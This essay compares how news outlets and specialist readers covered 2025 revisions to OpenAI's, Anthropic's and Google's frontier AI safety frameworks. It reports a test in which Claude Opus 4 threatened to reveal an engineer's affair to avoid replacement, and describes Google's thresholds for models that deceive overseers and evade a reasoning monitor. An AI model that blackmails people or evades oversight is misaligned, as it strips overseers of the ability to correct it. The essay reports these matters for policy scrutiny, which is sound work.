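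Euronews quoted both sentences, so its readers saw most of the conditions. Its own wording was less careful. It said the policy meant that OpenAI "could do the same" if a rival released a threatening model, but the clause concerns the level of safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI still classified risks as low, medium, high or critical, although OpenAI had just abolished two of those levels.

The Decoder kept one condition, that overall risk must not increase. Goldman and Kahn quoted the blog post's first sentence, stopped before the "However", and followed it with two hostile reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw a race to the bottom and thought that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Their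 suspicion may well be justified, but Goldman and Kahn did not tell Fortune's readers that OpenAI had used the phrase "race to the bottom" in the clause itself, to explain why it promised to stay more protective than the rival.

| Source | Confirm the rival's conduct | No meaningful rise in overall risk | Acknowledge it publicly | Stay more protective | Share evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blog post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
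| Axios | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goldman and Kahn, Fortune | No | No | No | No | No |
| Euronews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stein-Perlman | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the two specialist readers trusted OpenAI much, but both were milder about this clause than the critics in Fortune. Stein-Perlman called the section good. He doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but thought a promise to announce and justify weaker safeguards was better than none. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

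Mowshowitz quoted the clause in full and thought it could create good incentives, since OpenAI would have to point out that another lab was acting irresponsibly. He wanted OpenAI to name the lab and explain what it had done. He also noticed that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and suggested that a trusted third party check that OpenAI's protections included everything the rival's did and more. He still worried that OpenAI might use the clause as an excuse, especially when the rival's model was well behind OpenAI's.

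An earlier passage in the framework may matter as much as section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what rivals have released and how well they have safeguarded it. This is part of every ordinary review, and OpenAI does not have to announce it. If a rival protects its models poorly, OpenAI's safeguards could therefore look sufficient without anyone invoking section 4.3. None of the articles in the table discussed this passage.

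### Fortune's sentence about critical risk

Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI "would even consider releasing" a model that presented critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some basis in the framework, since Section 4.3 covers Critical capability. The blog post omitted this, so the reporters had probably looked at the full text.

But the clause permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, not to release a model. The halt on development at Critical still applies, and once work resumes, OpenAI must use the protections it specifies. It is unclear whether section 4.3 could relax the halt itself. If read broadly, it might, and a Critical model could then reach the public sooner because of a rival's actions. Fortune reported that possibility as settled policy and left out all the conditions.

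The sentence also overstated the rival's role. As Mowshowitz pointed out, OpenAI planned to keep releasing models past the High and even the Critical threshold if it judged the safeguards good enough. That plan did not depend on what other companies did.

Fortune compared the new policy with the old promise not to release anything above "medium risk". The comparison is misleading because the old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while High and Critical now describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. A model with High capability could qualify for release under either version. Mowshowitz called the new wording "a rather large retreat", but concluded that the treatment of High models had not changed in practice.

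OpenAI did change the kind of proof it requires. The advisory group now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whereas OpenAI previously relied on a second round of test scores. Stein-Perlman considered the old method totally inadequate because a safeguarded model will usually refuse a dangerous question from a tester, but a determined user can get around the refusal. OpenAI itself described the old approach as flawed. The new method examines each safeguard separately, for example by paying outsiders to try to defeat it. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but complained that OpenAI never specified how much assurance would be enough. Without a specified threshold, a company can claim to have "sufficiently" minimised almost any risk.

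### The missing promise to test fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of material. Safety testers can fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it might become if someone trained it to, for example, design a pathogen. Without such a test, a company may mistake a model's ordinary performance for the limit of its abilities.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards. The 2025 text has no such general promise. OpenAI instead committed to testing a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It said it would adapt its methods to the access it expected attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone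 who has them can train it further. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private, so the example did not apply to them.

OpenAI could still fine-tune a model for testing, and it listed offering fine-tuning to customers as a change that might require a new assessment. But it no longer had to produce a specially trained version of every leading model. The appendix describes this part of the rewrite as providing "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, and does not mention that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

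Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed this. He had already found, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, that OpenAI was the only company to have promised tests of this kind. He called its vision "truly laudable" but found little public evidence that it was following through. A commenter who had worked on dangerous-capability tests since 2022 recalled warning colleagues then that the tests would be worse than useless if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. His colleagues had assured him that it eventually would.

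After the rewrite, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". By the next afternoon, Goldman and Kahn had covered his post in Fortune. They reported his complaint that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and added that he was happy overall to see an update. They did not explain what fine-tuning was for, so readers might well have assumed that OpenAI would stop testing fine-tuned products before selling them, but Adler was concerned about versions that OpenAI would create purely for testing.

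Euronews covered the post at greater length two days later. It mentioned the 2023 promise and included both Adler's concession that dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, and his request that OpenAI be clearer about having dropped this one. It then reported, incorrectly, that OpenAI would now test only models whose weights it planned to release, which would have meant that OpenAI had stopped testing nearly everything it sold. The restriction applied only to tests of fine-tuned versions, and planned weight release was just an example of when those tests would be done.

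Stein-Perlman mentioned the same promise in a footnote, quoting the old sentence and saying that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuning. Fortune and Euronews quoted Adler but not Stein-Perlman. Adler had the advantage of being a former employee with a short, quotable accusation in a public post, while Stein-Perlman's footnote was the eleventh in a long set of technical notes.

Mowshowitz published his reading on 2 May, more than two weeks after the release. Near the top, he warned readers not to rely on the appendix as a list of changes, because it was incomplete. He was right, although he did not mention the fine-tuning promise. At least five changes between the two versions are missing from both the appendix and the blog post.

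| In 2023 | In 2025 | Who pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning given as an example, for models with released weights | Adler; Stein-Perlman in part |
| New tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled | No fixed interval | No one in this comparison |
| Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | Stein-Perlman |
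| A standing search for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on the list | No equivalent | Stein-Perlman, Mowshowitz |
| Leadership consults the board when appointing the advisory group | Leadership appoints the group | No one in this comparison |

Some of these changes are greater losses than others. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored its promise of independent audits, so he found the weaker wording more honest. He was also glad that OpenAI had dropped the "unknown unknowns" category, which he thought had never made sense. Mowshowitz considered that category essential, because a framework that covers only dangers OpenAI can already describe will not help with a model that poses a new one. The loss of the testing interval was more concrete. Mowshowitz had praised the interval in 2023 as stricter than Anthropic's, but he did not mention its removal.

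### How binding the new text was

Stein-Perlman thought the new structure more sensible than the old one. He particularly liked that it addressed misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in models that OpenAI's own staff use. The first framework had devoted a single sentence to misalignment. But he did not consider the document much of a commitment, and expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion and judged the new version a step backwards overall, though he credited OpenAI with not pretending to bind itself.

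An academic study, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), reached much the same view five months later using a more formal method. It classified the framework's clauses by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and compared the tracked categories with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. It found that OpenAI requested tests for a small minority of those risks and demanded none, mainly because the chief executive could bypass the advisory group and reject its recommendations.

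The study is convincing on the chief executive's powers, which OpenAI spelled out, but weaker on the deleted "low" and "medium" levels. Coggins and colleagues inferred that by removing them, OpenAI encouraged the release of models with Medium capabilities. But the 2023 version already allowed such releases, and OpenAI had released o1 with Medium ratings for persuasion and for biological and chemical risk. The study reproduced the conditions of section 4.3 accurately, but only in an endnote. Its summary of findings mentioned only that rivals' behaviour could make riskier releases easier.

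Fortune's article also mentions that some Members of the European Parliament had objected to a draft code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act, in which mandatory tests for disinformation and threats to democracy had become voluntary. They were not reacting to OpenAI. The code and OpenAI's framework moved in the same direction on persuasion at about the same time, but the article does not link the two decisions.

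The table below applies all six questions of the reading test.

| Source | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Compares versions | Finds an unannounced change | Gives conditions of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Decoder | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | In part |
| Goldman and Kahn, Fortune | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
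| Euronews | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stein-Perlman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coggins and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

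## Anthropic's security change before Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, a month after OpenAI replaced its entire framework. In the new version, Anthropic rewrote one footnote, about which insiders it had to be able to stop from stealing a model under ASL-3 protections. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model.

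### The insiders Anthropic no longer had to stop

ASL-3 combined two standards. The Deployment Standard dealt with misuse of the model by its users, and the Security Standard dealt with theft of its weights, which would let a thief run the model without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the Security Standard's goal as being "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". The list leaves out government programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

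If a model required the Security Standard and Anthropic had not met it, the company had to pause training of any model at least as capable. Failing to meet the Deployment Standard did not require such a pause.

The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". Anthropic had worded it differently in version 2.1, six weeks earlier.

| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
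| Risk that Anthropic promises to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or can ask for temporary access |
| When protections will improve | During "ASL-4 preparations" | During "preparations for higher security levels" |

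Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. An engineer who could request an hour's access to the systems that process the weights was out of scope, however amateurish her plan. The new promise still covered employees who had no route to those systems, such as a recruiter, and who therefore had the least opportunity to steal a model.

The main text of both versions excluded government programmes that worked through "insider compromise", so the wording about states changed less than it seems to. The important addition was insiders with access who act for themselves, a criminal group or a rival company.

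Anthropic published a redline of the edit, explained its reasons in the policy's changelog and posted a note on its website. But both the note and the changelog left out the definition of "sophisticated", so a reader who relied on either would probably have pictured a small number of expert spies.

### Greenblatt's objections

In the changelog, Anthropic argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 called for protection against these insiders. The first was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worried that large numbers of people might get access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating all of a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that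 risk much. The second danger was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4. For this danger, Anthropic mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require anyone to steal it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, challenged these reasons on 23 May, nine days after the edit and one day after the launch. In a thread on X, which he republished on LessWrong and among *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements. He singled out the definition that Anthropic had omitted from its summaries. Anthropic had not explained the term "systems that process model weights", and Greenblatt did not know what fraction of employees could access such systems, but he guessed that it might be high.

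His best argument concerned outsiders. Criminal hackers were still in scope, and they often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic could not stop the employee, he doubted that it could stop the hacker. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's launch announcement, partly answers this by describing more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a large model would take a long time to copy. Both would hinder a thief with a stolen account and an employee acting alone. But Anthropic chose these measures itself, and the amended footnote did not require it to make them good enough to stop someone with access.

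Greenblatt also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the company stops trying to protect the weights from employees, they lose this simple way of noticing that its security has fallen short.

He was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's argument about weapons, although he thought a stolen model might spread widely even if the thief had wanted it for another purpose. He found the argument about automated research much weaker. The ASL-3 Security Standard had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, at which it could produce roughly two years of AI progress in one year. A model just short of that would be extremely valuable to a less careful company or a hostile government. Anthropic's explanation about sabotage does not address this. But the objection was about future models. In February 2026,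 shortly before it replaced version 2.2, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached even the lower research threshold.

Greenblatt suspected, but did not claim to know, that Anthropic's defences had met the new standard but not the old one, which would have put the company in breach of its policy until it changed the footnote. He listed ways Anthropic might have complied, such as using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or keeping the weights only in secure storage until the edit. The policy allowed interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. He also credited Anthropic with publishing and explaining its changes, and thought most other companies' safety policies were worse. The redline was online, but one of his readers could not find it and asked where it was.

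### How many people the footnote covered

The question of how many people had access came up again in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy included corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. If an executive at one of those companies ordered such a team to copy Claude's weights, the team would have physical access to the machines, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop it.

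Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him the May edit addressed his concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope and cited the same edit.

That answer works only if a cloud provider's executives count as Anthropic's "insiders". Karnofsky thought this reading was natural and cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat. Habryka had assumed that the word meant people who work at Anthropic, and said that everyone he had asked outside the company read it the same way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had imagined.

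These were guesses, and Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote concerns access to systems that process the weights, which is broader. Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic had called the edit minor, but six months later its staff and a careful outside reader disagreed about whom it covered.

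### The promise to define ASL-4

Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published in Obsolete on the day of the launch, covered a different change. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had now reached ASL-3, and Lovely reported that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

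An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article with this response but maintained that the original promise had been more specific. The promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level.

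Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had defined a weapons threshold that it expected to require ASL-4. A model would reach it if it could help a moderately resourced state substantially improve its weapons programme. But Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 protections, and wrote that it planned to add more about them "in a future update". An Anthropic employee who called Lovely's claim false in an online discussion also cited the AI R&D-4 threshold, but this was a mistake because, despite its number, AI R&D-4 triggered only the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case about misalignment.

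The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was also incomplete. According to the changelog, Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its website summary of version 2.1, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Lovely initially missed the explanation in the policy document, and corrected the article to say where it was.

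Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. Under the 2023 promise, it would have had to define ASL-4 one level earlier, so that outsiders could examine the plan before the company needed it. Anthropic did not break the policy in force on 22 May, but it had dropped the earlier deadline.

Lovely asked what a commitment meant if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not simply change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Everyone with a vote in this procedure belongs to Anthropic's leadership or its board. Lovely disclosed in the article that Omidyar Network, which funded him,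 had also invested in Anthropic. He did not mention the insider edit.

### TIME's exclusive

Billy Perrigo's exclusive for TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, appeared when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to Lovely, TIME had published it earlier that day, taken it down, and restored it around the time of the release.

Perrigo explained the framework far better than most reporters had explained OpenAI's. He described ASL-3 as protection for a model that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Jared Kaplan said that in trials graded by biosecurity experts, Claude Opus 4 performed significantly better at this kind of work than Google search or earlier models. Perrigo also reported that the safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that would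 scan users' questions and the model's answers, looking for long chains of questions about making a weapon. Anthropic would remove users who kept trying to defeat the safeguards, and it had paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a universal jailbreak.

In his interview, Kaplan illustrated the threshold with "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who might use the model to make a far more destructive weapon than he could without it. Anthropic could neither show that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous in this way nor rule it out.

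Perrigo did less well on security. He wrote that Anthropic had strengthened its defences so that the model was "protected against theft attempts by non-state actors". An employee who steals a model to sell it is a non-state actor, but eight days earlier Anthropic had excluded such employees from the policy's scope if they had access to the right systems. He also wrote of the policy that "so far, Anthropic has kept to it", which may well have been true of the amended text. He warned that companies could change or abandon such policies at will, but did not tell readers that Anthropic had just changed this one.

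Anthropic did not mention the edit in the main text of its launch announcement. It said only that it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", which sounds like routine progress unless the reader knows the company had just excluded those threats from the standard. Kaplan was also unlikely to volunteer the information. He had told Perrigo earlier in May, while Anthropic was finishing its protections, that the company did not want to affect customers.

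CNBC's report, which NBC DFW republished, repeated Anthropic's description of ASL-3 as a precaution and added that the company's other new model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need it. "Precaution" fairly described the evidence but could mislead readers about the rule. Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it, so ASL-3 was not just a voluntary extra for Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, paid more attention to the theft of weights, mentioned the new limits on outgoing data, and repeated Anthropic's statement that its safeguards made such theft significantly more difficult.

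### Blackmail in the headlines

Another part of the release was more newsworthy. In a test scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. It first made ethical appeals to the people in charge. When testers told it these had failed, it often threatened to reveal the affair. The BBC, TechCrunch and Axios all put blackmail in their headlines that week.

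Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* got the cause of ASL-3 wrong, reporting that Anthropic had activated the protections in response to the blackmail. Anthropic activated them because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons, and the new misuse filters were only for that danger. The article would have led readers to believe that the framework had caught the blackmail, but version 2.2 of the framework barely covered such behaviour. It did not require Anthropic to make a formal case about a model's misaligned goals until the model reached AI R&D-4.

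### The edit reaches TIME

On 17 July, eight weeks after the launch, TIME reported the change concerning insiders in an article about two new studies of AI companies' safety practices (Perrigo, 2025). One study was by SaferAI, a non-profit that grades companies' risk management. Anthropic still had the highest score, 35%, but its score had fallen since the previous October. TIME attributed the fall partly to the changes Anthropic had made days before releasing Claude 4, and partly to SaferAI's more detailed method. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called the change "very bad process". Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

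Perrigo deserves credit for returning to the subject, but he overstated the edit. He wrote that Anthropic had removed its commitments to tackle insider threats by the time it released models of this kind, but it had kept the commitment for insiders without access to the relevant systems. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the same study a day later and reported that SaferAI had used 65 criteria. The edit reached TIME only after SaferAI, a non-profit, made it part of a score, which a reporter could cover without comparing two versions of a footnote.

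### A narrower scope or a lowered bar

Anthropic's defenders can point to the redline and to a stated reason that makes some sense. If the main danger is that thousands of strangers could get a model's help with a biological weapon, an engineer who steals the model is a smaller problem than a universal jailbreak. Karnofsky argued in November that companies have their own reasons to limit access to a small, well-vetted group. A framework that requires protection against every conceivable thief could also divert money and staff from more useful work.

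The timing is harder to defend. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post comparing several companies' protections, presumes that Anthropic added the exclusion because it could not meet the old standard. There is no direct evidence of that, but the insider exclusion was the only change Anthropic recorded in version 2.2. The thresholds were the same as in March, when Anthropic still promised to mitigate "most insider risk", so its argument about weapons would have been just as good then. By May, Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard, and it did not explain in the changelog why it had reconsidered the footnote then.

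The policy had an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals were less careful. To use it, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. An ordinary amendment required neither. The edit changed the policy's scope and also relaxed a requirement that was about to take effect, which outsiders could see because Anthropic disclosed the change.

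Anthropic stopped using ASLs as binding triggers in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry protect models against insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" once those models can automate the work of large research teams.

Perrigo's two articles do not mention any official raising the edit, and neither do Lovely's or Greenblatt's. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, so at least one agency should have known about Claude Opus 4, but the promise did not cover changes to the policy's wording.

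The table treats the launch post as Anthropic's announcement. Perrigo's first article and Lovely's pass the last question because both reported that Anthropic could return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model. Greenblatt passes it because he explained the temporary restrictions that applied if ASL-3 protections were not ready. Lovely's article passes all six questions even though it doesn't mention the insider edit, because the table covers that edit in a separate column.

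| Source | Mentions the insider edit | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Compares versions | Finds an unannounced change | Gives conditions of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME, May | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lovely, Obsolete | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greenblatt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
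| Perrigo, TIME, July | Yes | No | No | In part | Yes | Yes | No |

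## Google's framework and the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, TechCrunch covered the omission within nine days and Fortune within fifteen. By comparison, Anthropic's footnote took two months to reach TIME, and then only as part of a score. By the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter about the missing report. Google had rewritten its entire safety framework seven weeks before releasing the model, but hardly any news outlet wrote about the new text.

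### One blog post, two changes

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025. The same day, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI Principles, a short ethical statement it first published in 2018. Google announced the new framework and the new principles in consecutive sections of one blog post, *Responsible AI*. It set out three new "core tenets" there but did not mention deleting its list of "AI applications we will not pursue".

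Reporters were much more interested in the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) appeared the same day, after Bloomberg saw screenshots of the earlier page. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, followed the next morning. Bicheno (2025) pointed out in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* that Google had not highlighted the change, but "plenty of media spotted it anyway".

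The framework got far less attention, even though Google had announced it openly. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) appeared by breakfast time in New York and included interviews. MediaPost's *Google Updates AI Principles Focused On Risk*, written for the advertising industry, also covered the framework, but its headline confused it with the AI Principles, a separate document. There is no full count of the articles on either subject, but few other outlets seem to have covered the framework.

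A promise not to build weapons is easy to understand. This one also had a history, because Google had adopted its principles after employees revolted against Project Maven, an American defence project. Bloomberg compared an old text with a new one that day, which was easy because a list had disappeared from the page. The framework, by contrast, was nine pages long, with some of its most important terms in footnotes.

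### Security levels and an exception without conditions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. For each misuse threshold, Google recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights. It took the security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which defines them by the attackers a company should be able to stop. Level 2 means stopping professional hackers looking for easy targets, Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 adds the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.

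| Area | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties | 2 |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | 2 |
| Cyberattacks, assistance | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | 2 |
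| AI research, assistance | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace | 3 |
| AI research, autonomy | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | 4 |

For a model that could help cause mass deaths, Google therefore recommended security that would not have to stop a dishonest employee. It argued that attackers with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a more capable thief could steal and publish them, and then anyone could use the model. Google wrote that a leak could be "highly damaging".

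Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), highlighted the "particularly high security levels" for AI research and did not mention Level 2. Stein-Perlman wrote that the levels in the table were low. A longer newsletter review that week was stricter. Its author wanted at least Level 3 for any model that reached a threshold, and doubted that even Level 4 was enough for fully automated research.

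Google also left itself room not to follow its framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google attached no conditions to this clause, unlike OpenAI's clause about reckless rivals, which critics in Fortune attacked two months later. In its announcement, Google explained that one company's security does less good if others don't match it, but did not say that its own adoption might depend on theirs. Semafor did not mention the clause either.

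Two other changes were missing from the announcement. Google had removed autonomy as a separate category of risk, explaining in a footnote that the new section on deceptive models covered most of the danger. It had also dropped its testing schedule. In the first version, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the new version, it intended to test them "regularly". The longer review mentioned both changes. Stein-Perlman quoted the new sentence about testing as an example of weak wording, but did not quote the schedule it replaced.

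### Models that deceive their overseers

The main addition in version 2.0 was a section on "deceptive alignment", which Google defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google set two thresholds. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google would then use an automated monitor to check the model's written reasoning for signs of scheming in high-stakes settings. A model reaches the second when it could undermine control despite such a monitor. Google had no safeguard for that and listed the problem as "future work".

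Semafor reported that the framework dealt with models that might trick humans into giving up control, but did not mention either threshold or the monitor. It quoted Helen King, DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, who welcomed new models that write out their reasoning and compared this to explaining your thinking in a school exam. Semafor told readers that people could look at a model's reasoning, but not that Google's first safeguard, the monitor, depended on it or that the company had nothing to replace it with. In an opinion section, the reporter added that deceptive models were "nothing to lose sleep over".

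Specialists were pleased that Google had included the subject. In the longer review, "we don't know how" was an acceptable answer, provided that Google would stop if a model reached the second threshold before Google had found a solution. Google did not promise this in the framework. It wrote only that its response to a model it could not make safe "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

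Stein-Perlman found the text "not very commitment-y" and quoted several sentences in which Google "intends" to test its models, "may" adjust the security levels, and "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk. He thought the rules on deployment might be firmer, and in one respect they were. Google would make a dangerous model generally available only after an internal body had approved a written argument that its safeguards were adequate.

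### Shutdown and manipulation in September

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 on 22 September. Technology desks found this version easier to turn into news. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) opened with the possibility of a model trying to stop people from switching it off or modifying it, and added that some recent models had plotted and used deception in tests. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) put shutdown and manipulation in its headline and reported that Google had set a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations.

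Axios described resistance to shutdown as one of several new threats, which was only partly right. Google had already covered systems that undermine human control in February, and a model that blocks its own shutdown is an obvious example. In the new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google wrote about AI agents that may be misaligned and "can become difficult to control". The idea was much the same as in February, when Google called the first threshold "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", a phrase less suited to a headline than "resisting shutdown".

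Manipulation was a new category for Google, which added a threshold for it five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A reader who saw only one of these stories could easily have misjudged where the industry was heading.

Google published the next revision, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026 and added that date to its September announcement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a specialist newsletter, identified it as the first version to appear without a press release. The analysis explained that Google had merged the categories for misalignment and AI research and introduced a stricter standard called Security Level 2+. It called the update an improvement overall, but described the new governance section as thin and said Google still relied too much on its own judgement.

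### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card with it. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the model was an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback from a limited group before the full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it launched the finished product. TIME later pointed out that by 3 April Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

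Six days after the TechCrunch report, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with three sets of public promises:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including their safety tests.
- Under a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it had promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations.
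- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had promised "public transparency" about how it assessed risks, and an explanation of how outsiders such as governments took part.

This was a closer reading than Fortune gave OpenAI's framework the following week. Nolan and Kahn quoted from all three texts and included the exception in the Seoul promise that lets a company withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also asked Google whether the British or American government had tested the model. Google did not answer, which they suggested might itself break the promise to explain the role of outsiders. A spokesperson had told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming".

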